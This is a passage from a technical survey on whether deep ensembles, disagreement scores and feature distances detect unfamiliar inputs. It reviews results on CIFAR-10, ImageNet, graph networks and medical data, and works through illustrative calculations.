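Suppose a shared shortcut fools every network on 8% of unfamiliar pictures, and each network has an independent 2% chance of being fooled by each of the rest. A single network is then fooled by about 9.8% of the pictures. All five members of an ensemble are fooled at once by 8.0%, and so are all 50 members of a larger one, because adding members removes almost all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. If each network had the same 9.8% error rate but all the errors were independent, five members would be fooled together by only about one picture in 110,000.

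### Disagreement among equally uncertain inputs

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the assumption on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Each ensemble had five networks with the same architecture. The shifted test sets contained new photographs collected by the original procedure, ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and artificially corrupted pictures.

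They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. It fits into a split much like the one for entropy. Let

U(p) = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The ensemble's U equals the members' average U plus the variance. In the earlier case with three members at 0.98 and two at 0.02, U is 0.4816 for the averaged probabilities and 0.0392 for each member. The difference, 0.4424, is the variance.

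As the assumption predicts, the members disagreed more on the shifted pictures. But when Abe and colleagues compared only pictures on which the average member was equally uncertain, most of the difference disappeared. The remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the variance is 0.01 on pictures that are easy for individual networks and 0.10 on hard ones, whether the pictures are familiar or shifted. If 10% of the familiar pictures and 40% of the shifted ones are hard, the average variance is 0.019 on familiar pictures and 0.046 on shifted ones. Disagreement more than doubles, but only because more of the shifted pictures are hard. Someone who already knew how uncertain the average member was about a picture would learn nothing more from the variance about whether it was familiar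 or shifted.

This is a problem for the common practice of treating disagreement among members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and their average uncertainty as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. If the two were separate, a shift should raise disagreement even when average uncertainty stays fixed. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way in an example where they could compute it. The weakness therefore seems to lie in using random starts to represent the possible models, not in measuring disagreement.

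### Whether one larger network can do the same

If disagreement adds so little of its own, a single network that predicts equally well might be just as useful. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one larger network whose Brier score was nearly the same, about 0.084 on familiar CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.210 on newly collected ones. For each picture, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet18. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on the familiar pictures and 0.76 on the new ones. The ensemble and the larger network mostly helped with the same pictures, overlapping about as much as two equally good ensembles would.

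Across many single networks, accuracy on familiar pictures closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, and plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The ensembles fell on the same line. They were more accurate on shifted pictures than their members were, but only by as much as their accuracy on familiar pictures would predict. This also held for ensembles that combined different architectures, so a shared architecture can't be the whole explanation.

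Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, found that doubling the number of filters in a network did not help under medium and strong distortion. The two groups tested different things. Ovadia and colleagues widened the network and measured the effect, while Abe and colleagues chose larger networks that already matched the ensemble on familiar data. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network isn't always easy to train, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

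The shifted pictures in these experiments all belonged to the trained classes. A blurred picture of a cat still has a correct label, so the ensemble members may agree on it because they are right. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the members respond to a picture from outside those classes, such as an airplane.

### Unfamiliar classes at ImageNet scale

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tested five ResNet-50 networks on new classes. The familiar data were 200 ImageNet classes, and the nine unfamiliar datasets ranged from similar ImageNet classes to textures, colonoscopy frames and random noise.

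One of the scores they compared is the energy score, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Like the maximum logit, it depends on the overall level of the logits. The earlier logits of 4 and 1 have an energy of −4.05. Logits of −2 and −5 have the same softmax confidence but an energy of 1.95, which is a stronger sign of an unfamiliar input.

The table gives FPR@95, so lower is better:

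| Score | Mean of nine datasets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist (nature photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax confidence | 66.6% | 82.2% | 60.8% |
| Single network, entropy | 62.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Single network, energy | 47.7% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 58.0% | 80.9% | 57.2% |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 57.5% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 78.8% | 84.2% | 90.1% |
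| Ensemble, average energy | 43.4% | 80.5% | 40.1% |

Mutual information did worse on average than the entropy of a single network, even though it requires five networks. On iNaturalist it accepted 90.1% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 95% for a detector that ignored its input.

The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. Going from one network to five lowered the mean by about four points for both entropy and energy. Switching a single network from entropy to energy lowered it by 14 points. But no score helped much with the similar classes, where every detector accepted at least 80%.

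### Why mutual information can rank inputs the wrong way

Mutual information is high only when members are confident and contradict each other. If every member spreads its probability over many classes, their outputs can't differ very much. Two invented pictures show what this does to the ranking (entropies are in bits):

| Picture | Members' probabilities of "cat" | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
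|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but hard | Four at 0.98, one at 0.02 | 0.745 | 0.604 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 | 1.000 | 0.059 |

Predictive entropy ranks the unfamiliar picture as more suspicious than the familiar one, but its mutual information is about ten times lower. The ensemble members disagree on its label, but each spreads its probability so widely across the labels that this disagreement adds little to the mutual information.

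Hard familiar pictures also raise the threshold. To accept 95% of familiar pictures, a detector based on mutual information has to accept most of the ones on which members confidently disagree. This lets through unfamiliar pictures on which every member is merely unsure. Xia and Bouganis found that many of their unfamiliar pictures were of this kind. Mutual information failed on them because it subtracts the members' average entropy, which was itself a good warning.

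The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. That dataset consists of unfamiliar pictures chosen because a trained ResNet gave them confident labels. Entropy works poorly on such pictures, and the ensemble accepted 77.5% of them when using predictive entropy. Xia and Bouganis suspect that their own networks were also more confident on these pictures, and so could confidently disagree with one another. They mention a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement detected when models confidently copied the input instead of translating it.

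ImageNet-O is the closest of the nine datasets to the airplane labelled "cat" with 97% confidence, so it would be a mistake to dismiss mutual information because of its average. But mutual information measures disagreement, so it only helps if other networks don't make the same mistake. When a picture is chosen because it fooled one network, that network's high confidence may come from its random initialization, and the rest of the ensemble can then reveal the error by disagreeing. The ensemble won't catch the error if the picture exploits a shortcut that all the networks learned, because they will all be fooled.

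### An ensemble as a vote of detectors

When Xia and Bouganis scored pictures by entropy or energy, ensembles still detected unfamiliar ones better than single networks did. In their explanation, each network is already a detector with its own score, and different networks miss different pictures, so averaging the scores lets some networks compensate for what others miss. This explanation does not rely on disagreement between networks as a warning.

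Suppose three networks produce entropies of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 for one airplane, and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for another. If entropies above 0.5 are flagged, the first network misses the first airplane and the second network misses the second. The average entropy is 0.6 for each airplane, so the combined detector flags both.

An argument similar to the earlier one for averaging class probabilities applies if each network's score is converted into a probability that the input is unfamiliar. Because −log is convex, the log loss of the averaged probability is never greater than the average of the networks' log losses. The averaged probability can still do worse than the best network, and the guarantee does not extend to FPR@95.

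The results fit this explanation. Predictive entropy is the sum of average member entropy and mutual information, which measures disagreement. Average member entropy alone did about as well as predictive entropy (57.5% against 58.0%), and almost five points better on iNaturalist, which suggests that disagreement wasn't responsible for the gain. Adding disagreement did help on textures. Among pictures with the same average member entropy, Xia and Bouganis found slightly more disagreement on textures than on familiar pictures, but nearly the same amount on the other two datasets they plotted. Abe and colleagues had found a similar pattern for shifts within known classes.

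### Larger networks can disagree less

How much ensemble members disagree also depends on their size. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case that can be worked out exactly, in which each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble.

Suppose four networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. If we group them into two pairs, each containing a 0.9 and a 0.1, both pairs average 0.5, so the mutual information between the pairs is zero. The networks disagree as much as before, but averaging within each pair hides the disagreement.

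Large groups of independently trained networks have nearly the same average prediction for almost any input, even one far from the training data. If each group contains M networks, the variance between group averages is 1/M of the variance between single networks, so the averages converge as M grows.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first treating each network as a separate ensemble member and then combining them into progressively larger groups, up to two groups of 12. On photographs of house numbers, mutual information moved toward zero as the groups grew. AUROC also fell slowly, and although the decline was small, Kirsch points out that it was enough to erase a state-of-the-art detector's advantage over a simple entropy baseline.

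A single wide network may average in a similar way, because each layer combines the outputs of many units. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling and tested it with ten-member ensembles of small networks trained on handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on familiar digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing.

However, the AUROC for separating digits from clothing rose slightly, probably because disagreement fell most on the familiar digits. The disagreement scores shrank but kept their order. A team that switched to wider networks could therefore keep the same score but would need a new threshold, because the old one might accept nearly everything. The improvement may also be specific to digits. Kirsch cites experiments by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 became considerably worse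 at detection as they grew.

In another test, Kirsch extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide network trained on digits. Together they recovered much of the mutual information of an ordinary ensemble, which suggests that the wide network contained varied components whose differences did not show in its output. But their predictive entropy detected images of clothing less well than the original network's did. The results are consistent with implicit ensembling, but Kirsch says other explanations are possible.

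### Graph networks that barely disagree

A graph network processes connected data, such as atoms in a molecule or sensors along roads. Each layer updates a node's features by combining them with those of its neighbors, a process called message passing. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ordinary deep ensembles of such networks on eight datasets.

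One study measured the benefit of an ensemble by comparing how much probability the ensemble and a single network gave the correct answers. In well-known studies of image classification, ensembles typically gave about 20% more. For graph classification, the gain was below 1%. For predicting numbers, it was usually about 5% and at most about 14%.

The most striking failure was on road traffic, where the networks had to estimate speeds at locations without measurements. The loss in the table penalizes both inaccurate predictions and misleading uncertainty, while the typical error ignores the uncertainty. Lower is better for both:

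| Method | Loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Five-member ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant forecast, yet its loss was much worse because it claimed far too much certainty. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the loss for an error e is

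loss = ½ log(2πs²) + e² / (2s²)

Under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a forecast that is off by 1 with a predicted standard deviation of 1 has a loss of 1.42, while one that is off by only 0.8 with a predicted standard deviation of 0.3 has a loss of 3.27. On the map of the road network, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at the locations with measurements, although it should be higher away from them.

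Vieira and colleagues also checked where the small gains came from. On two of the three number-prediction datasets they examined, combining the ensemble's average prediction with the uncertainty of one randomly chosen member gave nearly the same loss as the full ensemble. The gains on those two datasets came from slightly more accurate predictions, not from measuring disagreement.

The members gave nearly the same answers even though their weights differed. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which would be surprising if the weights were nearly identical. Training from different random starts therefore does not guarantee varied predictions.

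### Why message passing limits disagreement

Vieira and colleagues explain the agreement with a bound based on smoothness. Message passing tends to give neighboring nodes similar predictions. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all connections, of the squared difference between the two connected nodes. (This is Dirichlet energy and has nothing to do with the energy score.) If the members match the training labels exactly and their energy is at most ρ on average, then

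total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where E_min is the lowest energy that fits the labels. The number λ comes from the structure of the graph and is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

Three sensors in a row are enough to see how this works. The outer two have measured values of 0 and 1, and the members predict the middle one. The smoothest prediction is 0.5, with an energy of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A member that instead predicts 0.5 + d has an energy of

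(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d²

If the average energy is at most 0.7, the average of d² is at most 0.1. The formula gives the same result, since λ is 2 for this graph and (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.1. With five unmeasured sensors between the outer two, λ drops to about 0.27, so the same spare energy allows more than seven times as much total variance.

The bound limits how far the members can be from one another, but they can all still be far from the truth. If a local road closure makes the real speed at the middle sensor 3, smoothness can still lead every member to predict something close to 0.5, so they agree on a wrong answer.

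The explanation covers predictions for individual nodes but not for whole graphs, such as molecules, and it doesn't explain why the Bayesian graph network did so much better on the traffic data. It does fit the ensemble's largest gain, which came on a dataset where connected nodes often have different labels and so the predictions have to be less smooth.

### Evidence in favor of disagreement

Several recent comparisons are more favorable. Hofman and colleagues, whose argument for matching the score to the task came up earlier, trained ensembles of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three measures of disagreement. The table gives AUROC for three unfamiliar datasets:

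| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Places365 (photographs of scenes) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Disagreement about the top label | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.776 |

The last measure doesn't reflect differences in confidence. If one member gives "cat" 0.98 and another gives it 0.55, both predict the same label, so the measure is zero. That probably explains its poor results.

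Mutual information was the best of the three, but the comparison did not include softmax confidence, entropy or energy. Softmax entropy had higher AUROCs against CIFAR-100 and house numbers in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests. The networks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to assume that the best measure of disagreement is also the best detector. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) reached the same conclusion about mutual information in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, but the two papers share their authors and method, so they are hardly independent evidence.

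Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared a deep ensemble with a single network in *probly*, which introduces a software package for measuring uncertainty. They used ResNet50 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. The ensemble clearly outperformed the single network at detecting textures and iNaturalist pictures as unfamiliar, but the single network was highly competitive at rejecting likely mistakes on familiar pictures.

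The strongest evidence that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence comes from medical records. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, using 44 measurements per patient, and then tested them on newborns. With a Bayesian neural network, mutual information, which measures disagreement, had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.688 for softmax confidence. With a deep ensemble, mutual information reached 0.752. Mutual information from the same Bayesian method was also better at telling small images of Japanese characters from images of clothing, with an AUROC of 0.724 compared with 0.665 for softmax confidence.

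The gap between 0.802 and 0.752 suggests that how the varied predictions are produced can matter as much as the score. Toure and Stephens tried two other measures of disagreement on the ensemble, and all three had AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.753. They describe their tests as comparisons between scores and don't claim that any score is a reliable detector in general.

They also found a case where disagreement helped reject mistakes. A Bayesian network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and the researchers measured the share of serious cases it wrongly called safe among those it kept. At 80% coverage, that share was 43.9% with softmax confidence, 33.9% with mutual information, and 30.2% with a score that measured disagreement only about the serious grades. Mutual information is usually a poor choice for rejecting mistakes of every kind, but these mistakes involved rare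 classes, and missing a serious case was worse than raising a false alarm.

### What could explain the conflicting results

These results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Hofman and colleagues ranked mutual information against other measures of disagreement, while Xia and Bouganis ranked it against entropy and energy. Mutual information can be the best measure of disagreement and still do worse than entropy or energy. An ensemble can also beat a single network because averaging improves its scores, even if disagreement among its members adds nothing.

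How confident the individual members are on unfamiliar inputs probably explains more. On most of the ImageNet-scale datasets, members were often unsure about these inputs, so entropy detected them well and mutual information was low. On ImageNet-O, members were probably confident but disagreed with each other, and mutual information worked best. The intensive-care records may resemble ImageNet-O. Only 8.6% of the patients in that dataset died, so a network could easily become confident that almost any patient would survive. Tabular measurements can also range more widely than pixel values, and the earlier proofs about ReLU networks show how confidence can rise as inputs move farther from the training data. Neither study tested this explanation directly on both kinds of data.

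Xia and Bouganis found mutual information far worse than a single network's entropy on iNaturalist, but Hofman and colleagues found their ensemble clearly better than a single network on iNaturalist and textures combined. The studies reported different metrics, but that can't fully explain the conflict, because mutual information also had the lower AUROC on iNaturalist in Xia and Bouganis's study (0.820 against 0.896). Hofman and colleagues also used all of ImageNet instead of 200 classes, scored each method by its own measure of epistemic uncertainty, and averaged the iNaturalist results with those on textures, where disagreement had helped before. Settling the matter would require computing every score from the same networks on the same pictures.

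A team can run that comparison on its own ensemble without training more models, since predictive entropy, average member entropy, mutual information and average energy can all be computed from the same logits. The result may differ between kinds of unfamiliar input, and a system can use one score for inputs on which the members are unsure and another for inputs on which they disagree. But none of these scores would flag the airplane if all five members gave it logits of 6 for cat and 1 for dog, because their confidence would be 0.993, their mutual information would be zero, and their energy would be lower than for many ordinary cat images.

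## Whether uncertainty about the label can reveal an unfamiliar input

Softmax confidence, entropy and mutual information all measure uncertainty about which trained class an input belongs to, not whether it belongs to any of them. Li and colleagues, who supplied the airplane example, argue that this is a basic flaw in nearly every detector built on an ordinary classifier, including deep ensembles. In their view, better scores and larger networks can reduce the resulting errors but can't remove the cause.

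### The argument and its converse

The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes, so it has no reason to learn features that don't help with that.
2. An object from another class can have the features that the classifier did learn.
3. The logits depend only on those features, so the object gets logits typical of a trained class, and its label uncertainty is low.
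4. An input with low label uncertainty can therefore come from outside all the trained classes, so a low score can't certify that an input is familiar.

In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. The network confidently labelled the dogs as trucks. Its confidence covered the same range for dogs as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups.

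A familiar input can also have high label uncertainty. A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, each of which is an ImageNet class. It is reasonable for a network to divide its probability among the three, but a detector based on entropy might then flag the photograph as unfamiliar.

The argument shows that low label uncertainty doesn't guarantee a familiar input, but not how often unfamiliar inputs get low uncertainty. This could be rare because a network may learn more features than its training strictly requires, and most objects from other classes may lack those features.

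### Two probabilities that can differ

A short calculation shows how far apart the two kinds of uncertainty can be. Let C be the density of a picture among cats, meaning roughly how often such a picture turns up there, and let D be its density among dogs. If cats and dogs are equally common, then

P(cat, if the picture is familiar) = C / (C + D)

Only the ratio of C to D matters. The probability that the picture is unfamiliar depends on other quantities:

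P(unfamiliar) = πU / (πU + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, U is the picture's density among unfamiliar inputs, and F = (C + D)/2 is its density among familiar ones. Suppose π is 1% and U is 1 for each of three pictures (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | C | D | P(cat, if familiar) | P(unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.02% |
| Airplane with cat-like features | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 67% |
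| Common but ambiguous animal | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.02% |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts the airplane and rejects the ambiguous animal. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should do the opposite. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio U/F. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other score catches more of them at the same rate of false alarms. But a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs estimates neither U nor F.

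### How often the scores failed

Li and colleagues measured the failure rate (FPR@95) of 14 ImageNet models, including ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks. The unfamiliar pictures were textures, nature photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the standard 1,000. Averaged over all models and datasets, the rate was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for entropy, the maximum logit and the energy score. Larger models did better but still accepted many unfamiliar pictures. On textures, the rate for softmax confidence was 66.2% with a ResNet-50 and 48.0% with the largest vision transformer.

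These rates are too high for a safeguard that has to work alone, but they are well below 95%, the rate for a detector that ignores its input. A softmax confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar pictures also flagged about a third of the unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also tested familiar pictures with uncertain labels, using human annotations to find ImageNet pictures to which several labels apply. Several models, from a ResNet-18 to the largest vision transformer, were more uncertain about these pictures than about other familiar ones. The AUROC for separating the ambiguous pictures from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The test used only the most ambiguous familiar pictures, so this figure doesn't describe performance on ImageNet as a whole. It is more relevant to a team whose ordinary inputs are cluttered scenes.

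A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar pictures. A ResNet-50 was highly confident about many pictures in the texture dataset's "striped" class, and every logit-based score performed about as well as guessing on that class.

The problem also occurs with text. The language model BART was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar examples. On SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores, no better than ignoring the input. Most unfamiliar examples also got through on QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, although the paper's text gives an FPR@95 above 92% and its table lists 82.6% to 88.4%.

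The SNLI result should be interpreted differently from the airplane example. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is a covariate shift, and many of the accepted answers may have been correct. The detector did not flag the sentences as coming from a new source, but that might not have mattered to a user who only wanted correct answers.

### Whether more familiar data makes detection worse

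Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't measure unfamiliarity, although supporters of Bayesian networks and ensembles would call it the right warning because it should be high wherever training left the answer open. Suppose a team could train a network on an unlimited supply of cat and dog pictures. The data would then determine the network's weights, and epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero for every input, including airplanes, even though airplanes would be as unfamiliar as before.

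In one experiment, a single linear layer was trained to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A Laplace approximation replaced each of the layer's fixed weights with a bell-shaped distribution around its best value, and predictions were averaged over those distributions. With little training data, the distributions were wide, which lowered confidence where predictions depended on uncertain weights. As the training set grew, the distributions narrowed and the extra benefit of modelling epistemic uncertainty disappeared, so detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened towards the level of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

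A linear layer is a favorable case for this argument. Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are two features of the input. Before training, each weight has a variance of 1, and the labels have noise with a variance of 1. In each of n training examples, a is 1 and b is 0. After training, the variance of the prediction is

a² / (n + 1) + b²

The argument holds for an unfamiliar input with a = 3 and b = 0, whose variance falls from 0.089 after 100 examples to 0.0009 after 10,000. An input with a = 0 and b = 3 has a variance of 9 however many examples the model trains on, because b never varied in the training data. More familiar data removes uncertainty about an unfamiliar input only if it determines the weights that affect the prediction for that input.

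A flexible network can contain many weights like w₂. Suppose one hidden unit computes max(0, x − 5), and every training input has x below 4. The unit outputs zero on all of them, so no amount of such data determines the weight w that connects it to the output. At x = 8 it adds 3w to the output. Networks that start with w at −1, 0 and 1 would add −3, 0 and 3 there, even though they agree on every training example. (Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, would reduce this disagreement.)

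*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports this kind of divergence in trained models. When the training inputs were only 0 and 1, the models predicted well at both values but behaved differently from one another in between. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the models' behavior much more predictable throughout the interval.

### What the choice of model leaves open

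Flexibility alone doesn't guarantee that uncertainty stays high away from the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an extreme example with only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. A little data is enough to identify the right one, and the model then loses its epistemic uncertainty everywhere. The loss of uncertainty that worries Li and colleagues can therefore happen even with limited data.

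A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel behaves very differently. It assumes that the outputs at two inputs are closely related if the inputs are near each other, and almost unrelated if they are far apart. Suppose it observes the output at a single point over and over, with an initial variance of 1 everywhere. As the number of observations grows, the variance at distance r from that point approaches

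1 − exp(−r² / l²)

where l is the distance over which outputs stay related. With l = 1, the variance falls to 0 at the point itself but only to 0.63 at a distance of 1, and it stays above 0.999 at a distance of 3.

Ordinary neural networks don't behave this way by default. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which they could compute the Bayesian answer exactly. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs, and approximate calculations for networks of finite width gave consistent results. They conclude that the architecture and the assumptions about its weights strongly affect detection. They also think detection can conflict with accuracy, because assumptions that help a network generalize can lower its uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

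Having more weights than the task requires isn't enough either. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyzes networks with one hidden layer and more units than they need. Two identical units can split one unit's work 50/50 or 30/70 without changing the output. Even unlimited data can't determine the split, so the weights remain uncertain. But once the data determines the function, the variance of its output falls to zero, so the output can give no warning of an unfamiliar input even when the weights are very uncertain.

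Experiments with different amounts of data agree that there is no general rule. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ten-member ensembles of simple networks on CIFAR-10, varying both the width of the networks and the number of training pictures. They used mutual information to detect photographs of house numbers. It worked well for large networks with plenty of data, but its AUROC fell below 0.5 in two cases:

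- Small networks with plenty of data were less uncertain about the house numbers than about familiar pictures. This resembles the collapse in the linear example, although Fellaji and Pennerath had not found the cause.
- Large networks with little data had low mutual information even on familiar pictures, when theory would predict the most disagreement.

The results also qualify the decline with network size that Kirsch cites, because it depended on how much data the networks had.

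In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022), epistemic uncertainty separated familiar inputs from ImageNet pictures, and from heavily corrupted familiar ones, more clearly as the training set grew from 100 to 60,000 examples in 20 steps. This contradicts a general decline in separation with more data. One explanation is that more data lowered uncertainty on familiar inputs faster than on unfamiliar ones. The same pattern appears in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), where epistemic uncertainty fell with more training data but was considerably higher on an unrelated test set.

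The thought experiment is still a valid objection to defining unfamiliarity as epistemic uncertainty. Its prediction holds in practice when the familiar data determines the model's behavior on every input, as it does for the linear layer. For a flexible network, a team has to measure the effect.

### When the goal is to catch wrong answers

Later papers have largely accepted the distinction between label uncertainty and unfamiliarity. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites it as the reason not to judge epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, although its appendix reports detection results. Hofman and colleagues mention it as a caveat to their finding that mutual information was the best of three measures of disagreement. Paplhám and colleagues respond in the most detail, asking what decision a user wants the score to support.

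Many users only want to avoid wrong answers, so the cartoon cat labelled "cat" isn't a problem for them. If every input belongs to one of the trained classes, label uncertainty is the right quantity for them to use, even if a particular network estimates it badly.

New classes add another way to be wrong. Let u be the probability that an input belongs to none of the trained classes, and s the probability that its label is correct if it does belong to one. Then

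P(correct answer) = (1 − u) × s

A calibrated confidence score estimates s, the probability that the label is correct if the input is familiar, but does not account for u, the probability that the input is unfamiliar. For an airplane with s = 0.97, the probability of a correct answer is 0.96 if u is 0.01 but only 0.49 if u is 0.5. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, Chow's rule rejects this input when u exceeds about 0.07.

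How much this omission matters depends on how common new classes are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and receives ten airplanes among 10,000 inputs. It makes about 500 mistakes on familiar inputs and at most ten on airplanes, so a team would usually gain far more by rejecting the mistakes on familiar inputs. Rejecting airplanes becomes more important if they are much more common or if a single mistake on one could be disastrous.

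Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether methods that do well at one task do well at others. Their main measure was regret, the part of the error that a perfect predictor would avoid. If 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% a dog, the best answer, "cat", is wrong 40% of the time. A network that answers "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 20 percentage points. Measuring regret requires several human labels for each picture, and one of their datasets has about 50 for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures.

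They ranked 14 methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, on each task. The table gives the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Dataset | Regret and rejecting mistakes | Regret and detecting unfamiliar inputs (near / far) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with repeated labels | 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.04 |
| Apparent age of faces | 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.47 |

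The methods that best identified avoidable error were also the best at rejecting mistakes, but on CIFAR-10 their ranking barely predicted which would best detect unfamiliar inputs. That relationship was stronger for faces, so it depends on the data. The correlation between identifying avoidable error and rejecting mistakes could also be weak. It was only 0.25 on one set of tree photographs after training on the full distribution of human labels.

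This response supports using label uncertainty to reject likely mistakes, but it also strengthens the case against treating the same result as evidence that unfamiliar inputs are being detected. For noisy pictures or scans from another hospital, Li and colleagues would prefer a correct answer to a warning. The disagreement is about inputs for which no correct answer is available, where a detector needs information about u from a source other than label uncertainty.

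### Measuring distance in feature space

One source of that information is the feature vector from which the last layer computes the logits. A logit can ignore differences that a distance would register. The most common method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the average of each class, relative to how much familiar features normally vary:

distance² = (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

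Here f is the feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the familiar features. The warning score is the distance to the nearest class. A team can add this score to a trained network without changing its predictions, but must compute the averages and the covariance from the training set.

Suppose the average cat is at (2, 0) in a space of two features. The first feature separates cats from dogs and has a variance of 1, while the second has a variance of only 0.04. An airplane at (2, 1) has the same first feature as the average cat, so a network that uses only that feature confidently predicts "cat". But the airplane's squared distance from the average cat, scaled by the variance, is 1/0.04 = 25, large enough to stand out. An airplane at (2, 0) would have a distance of zero, so the method would fail too.

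Li and colleagues produced such an overlap by training a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The network had not needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, so when they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

Irrelevant features cause a different problem: their normal variation can hide an unfamiliar input, because the squared distance sums the contributions of all features. If 500 independent features each contribute 1 on average, the squared distance of a familiar input is about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. The airplane contributes 25 instead of 1 in one feature, which adds only 24 to the usual total and is within the normal variation. With 32 features, the standard deviation would be 8, and the same 24 would be a clear warning.

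On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose those directions, and a choice that helped with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and nature photographs. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They call its remaining errors irreducible, which is somewhat too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

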